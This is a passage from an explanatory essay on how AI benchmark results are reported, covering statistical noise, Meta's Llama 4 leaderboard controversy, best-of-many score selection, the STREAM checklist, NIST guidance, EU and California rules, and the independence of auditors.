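where v is the variance of d. With v at 0.0891, detecting a difference of three points takes about 780 bugs, and detecting one point takes about 7,000. The 500 bugs in the example can reliably detect only differences of about 3.7 points or more. From slightly different assumptions, Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

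An obvious objection is that careful benchmarks take too long to build. At the 40 hours per task that Cognition reports for FrontierCode, 1,000 tasks would take 40,000 hours of skilled work. But a small, careful benchmark may well be more useful than a large, careless one, as long as its makers state how small a difference it can detect. Running each question several times also makes smaller differences detectable. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. He advises against reducing noise by making a model's answers less random, because that changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score.

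Pairing takes almost no effort, but it requires results for each question, which leaderboards rarely publish. Developers could release these results for a private test without revealing the questions.

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) went beyond these formulas and recommended a family of statistical models that can account for differences between questions as well as between AI models. NIST tested this approach on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

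### The Llama 4 that people voted for

Formulas don't help if the tested model isn't the one people can use. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its score on LMArena, a public leaderboard also called Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results.

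Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared in second place on LMArena with a score of 1417, but Meta had submitted an "experimental chat version", which was not the model it released. Meta's announcement used that phrase, though it was easy to overlook. Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, first reported the ranking as the released model's and then corrected it. The released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

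LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes, along with the prompts and answers. The experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emojis. When LMArena adjusted the ranking for length and formatting, that version fell from second place to fifth, so style explains part of its success but probably not all of it. The drop to 32nd is also less severe than it sounds, because many models on the leaderboard have nearly the same score. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters, and promised to tighten its policies.

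Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained its models on test sets, and blamed uneven quality on services that hadn't yet set the models up properly. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports his account that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Both men could be right, since every score could be genuine even though no single model had produced them all. A customer, however, can use only one model at a time.

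A different reporting fault made Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model than Maverick, look worse than it was. Artificial Analysis had been rejecting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". Once it accepted them, Scout's index score rose from 36 to 43, though the model hadn't changed. A report therefore needs to give the scoring rule as well as the exact model version.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

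In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta had also tested on the leaderboard in the weeks before the Llama 4 release. LMArena let companies test such variants under false names and publish only the score of the one they released.

Submitting several versions of a model and reporting only the best score can raise that score by luck alone. Suppose a company submits 27 identical copies of a model, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The scores will differ only by chance, and the highest will be, on average, about two standard errors, or 20 points, above the model's true level. The ordinary margin of error doesn't account for this, because it is calculated as if the score had not been picked for being high.

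Singh and colleagues checked this by submitting two identical copies of a small model. They scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The paper also simulates the gain from private testing, but reports it as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, so neither figure is much use.

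LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had picked arbitrarily, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error, that any company could test privately, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

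The reply is right about luck, since fresh votes on the released model will gradually correct a lucky score. Choosing the best of several versions is also good engineering if the company then releases that version. But more votes won't correct the score of a model that is better only at pleasing voters, and they come too late for people who read about the score on launch day. The overlapping margins don't refute the criticism, because this kind of noise lets a company gain by picking the highest score.

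Willison objected that LMArena's first response had ignored the unpublished scores, which would have shown how well a company's other attempts did. Singh and colleagues want every score published permanently and a limit on how many variants a company can test privately at once, for example three. LMArena agreed only to label a score "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes, and only if the company tested more than 10 models in parallel. The new votes help correct a lucky score, but the company's other scores stay unpublished.

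Both sides have a stake in this dispute, since LMArena was defending its own product and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Trying several versions of a model and reporting only the best can inflate its score on any benchmark. Readers could allow for this if developers added a sentence saying how many versions they tried.

### What the reporting standards require

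The most detailed checklist covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up its 28 criteria, published in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A report should give the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the methods used to get the model's best performance, the number of runs and the uncertainty. It should also say what result would have changed the developer's conclusion, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

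Anyone can grade a report against STREAM, though no one is required to. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives to each other, so the graders assessed 23. Sixteen were at least partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. No report gave an example question or full details of elicitation, or stated what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. All three graders had helped write STREAM, but they sent their judgements to the companies for comment. The reports came out before STREAM did, so the grades are a baseline rather than a measure of compliance.

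One of their examples shows how a missing detail can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's makers recommend a harder version, in which the model must find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that the newer model was no better at virology. The makers published their recommendation only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but it could have warned that the easier format might be hiding a difference.

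Publishing details of such tests could help someone misuse a model, so McCaslin and colleagues let a developer leave out sensitive details if it shows them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and prints that party's statement in the report. This is a good answer to the objection that some details must stay secret, provided readers trust the third party. It also leaves developers no excuse for omitting harmless details, such as the number of questions.

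STREAM assesses only how an evaluation is reported, so a developer could meet every criterion with a badly designed test, although the detailed report would give readers a better chance of noticing the flaws.

NIST's guidance is more about how to run the test. Its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), which was open for comment until 31 March 2026, aims to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. It asks evaluators to define what they want to measure and then choose benchmarks that measure it. The first step can be difficult, since nearly half of the definitions in Bean and colleagues' review were of contested concepts. The guidance is voluntary, and nobody checks whether evaluators follow it. Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft, urged the agency to cover reliability as well as accuracy, because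 a model with a good average score can still be undependable.

A related document published in July by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, is narrower still. It doesn't cover how to build an evaluation, interpret the results or test safeguards, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents. These are reasonable limits for a document that several governments had to agree on, but many of the mistakes in recent evaluations were mistakes of interpretation, which the document doesn't cover. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, consider the lack of a common method a problem in itself. They compared public evidence on ten models and found no single broad safety protocol that developers had applied consistently to all of them.

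NIST has also begun some testing itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme in which the agency scores models on data their developers haven't seen. This would prevent developers from training on the test data or choosing a flattering score to report, at least if they can't submit dozens of versions. The programme starts with models that process images as well as text, so it covers only a small part of what developers claim.

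Weidinger and colleagues propose a much larger project, an evaluation science modelled on safety testing in other industries. They want tests that reflect real use, regular revision of those tests, and institutions with the money and authority to run them. They use car safety as an example of revision. Regulators first focused on bad driving, then on how well cars protect their occupants in a crash, and later, in Europe, on pedestrians and cyclists as well. In the United States, a 1966 law led to a federal agency that tests cars and enforces standards, and manufacturers had recalled millions of defective vehicles and tyres by the early 1980s.

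The comparison has limits, which Weidinger and colleagues partly acknowledge. A car has a known purpose, while people use a language model for things its makers never considered. A car model also stays on sale for years, so the results of a months-long crash test are still useful when they arrive. The proposal also costs more than a checklist. Running HELM, a broad set of benchmarks, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours on specialised chips for the open ones. That is a lot for a university group but little for a company that spends billions on computing.

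### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main legal and voluntary duties for the largest developers are these:

| | To test | To publish | To be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, with state-of-the-art methods | A summary, where it is needed to assess or reduce risk | A full report to the EU's AI Office, and outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | As the developer's own safety framework provides | The framework, and a report with each new model | No compulsory audit |
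| White House accord | Internal safety teams by 31 December 2026 | Not part of the announced deadlines | Outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must show that they comply, either by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice or by other means. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules, and it can also evaluate a model itself.

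Under the code, a developer sends the AI Office a full report on the model's risks but can leave sensitive material out of the published summary. The developer must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. The second exception is understandable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but outsiders will struggle to tell how seriously a company looked.

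California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. A large developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part, though it may lawfully report that none did. The developer may remove trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about catastrophic risk. The law leaves the choice of tests to the developer, so a company has fewer duties if its framework commits it to less.

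These rules concern severe risks, so they would not have required Meta to say which version of Llama 4 had received the votes behind its leaderboard rank. General laws against misleading advertising might apply, but they don't specify what a benchmark report should include. For most claims about what models can do, the only reporting standards are the voluntary checklists.

Legal rules could also lock in bad methods. If a law in 2024 had required developers to report SWE-bench Verified, they would still have to run a test that OpenAI itself has abandoned. The EU avoids this by asking for "state of the art" methods without naming any, and McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM "version 1" because they expect to revise it. But flexible wording lets a company argue that whatever it did was the state of the art. It seems safer for the law to require developers to report the exact version, the number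 of attempts and the uncertainty, which will matter for any test, and to leave the choice of tests to a body that can change it quickly.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

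The auditors may therefore start work a month before anyone has settled the standards they are supposed to apply. In addition, internal controls are a company's procedures, such as rules on who has to approve a release, so an auditor could confirm that a company followed all of them and still not know whether its tests measured anything useful.

### Auditors and the companies they audit

Under the accord, the companies hire their own auditors. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and a company can look for a lenient auditor. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies in other industries have misused safety evidence they controlled. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

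Refusing payment removes only part of the problem. METR takes no money for its assessments, but it needs the companies' permission to see their models and data, and OpenAI's staff had to approve the text of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Fear of losing access may make an unpaid evaluator as cautious as a paid one. Government testers depend less on the companies, but a government that wants its AI industry to succeed also has a stake in the results.

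A better arrangement would have companies pay for audits without choosing the auditors. Companies could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the auditors and set their fees. The auditor would need the right to publish its conclusions without the company's approval. The company could remove only details that would help an attacker or a competitor, and someone else should review those removals. This would take longer than letting companies hire whom they like, and there may not yet be enough qualified auditors.

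Until then, the audit report could state who chose the auditor, who paid, what the auditor was allowed to see and who could change the text. The six companies could agree to this at no cost before their auditors start.
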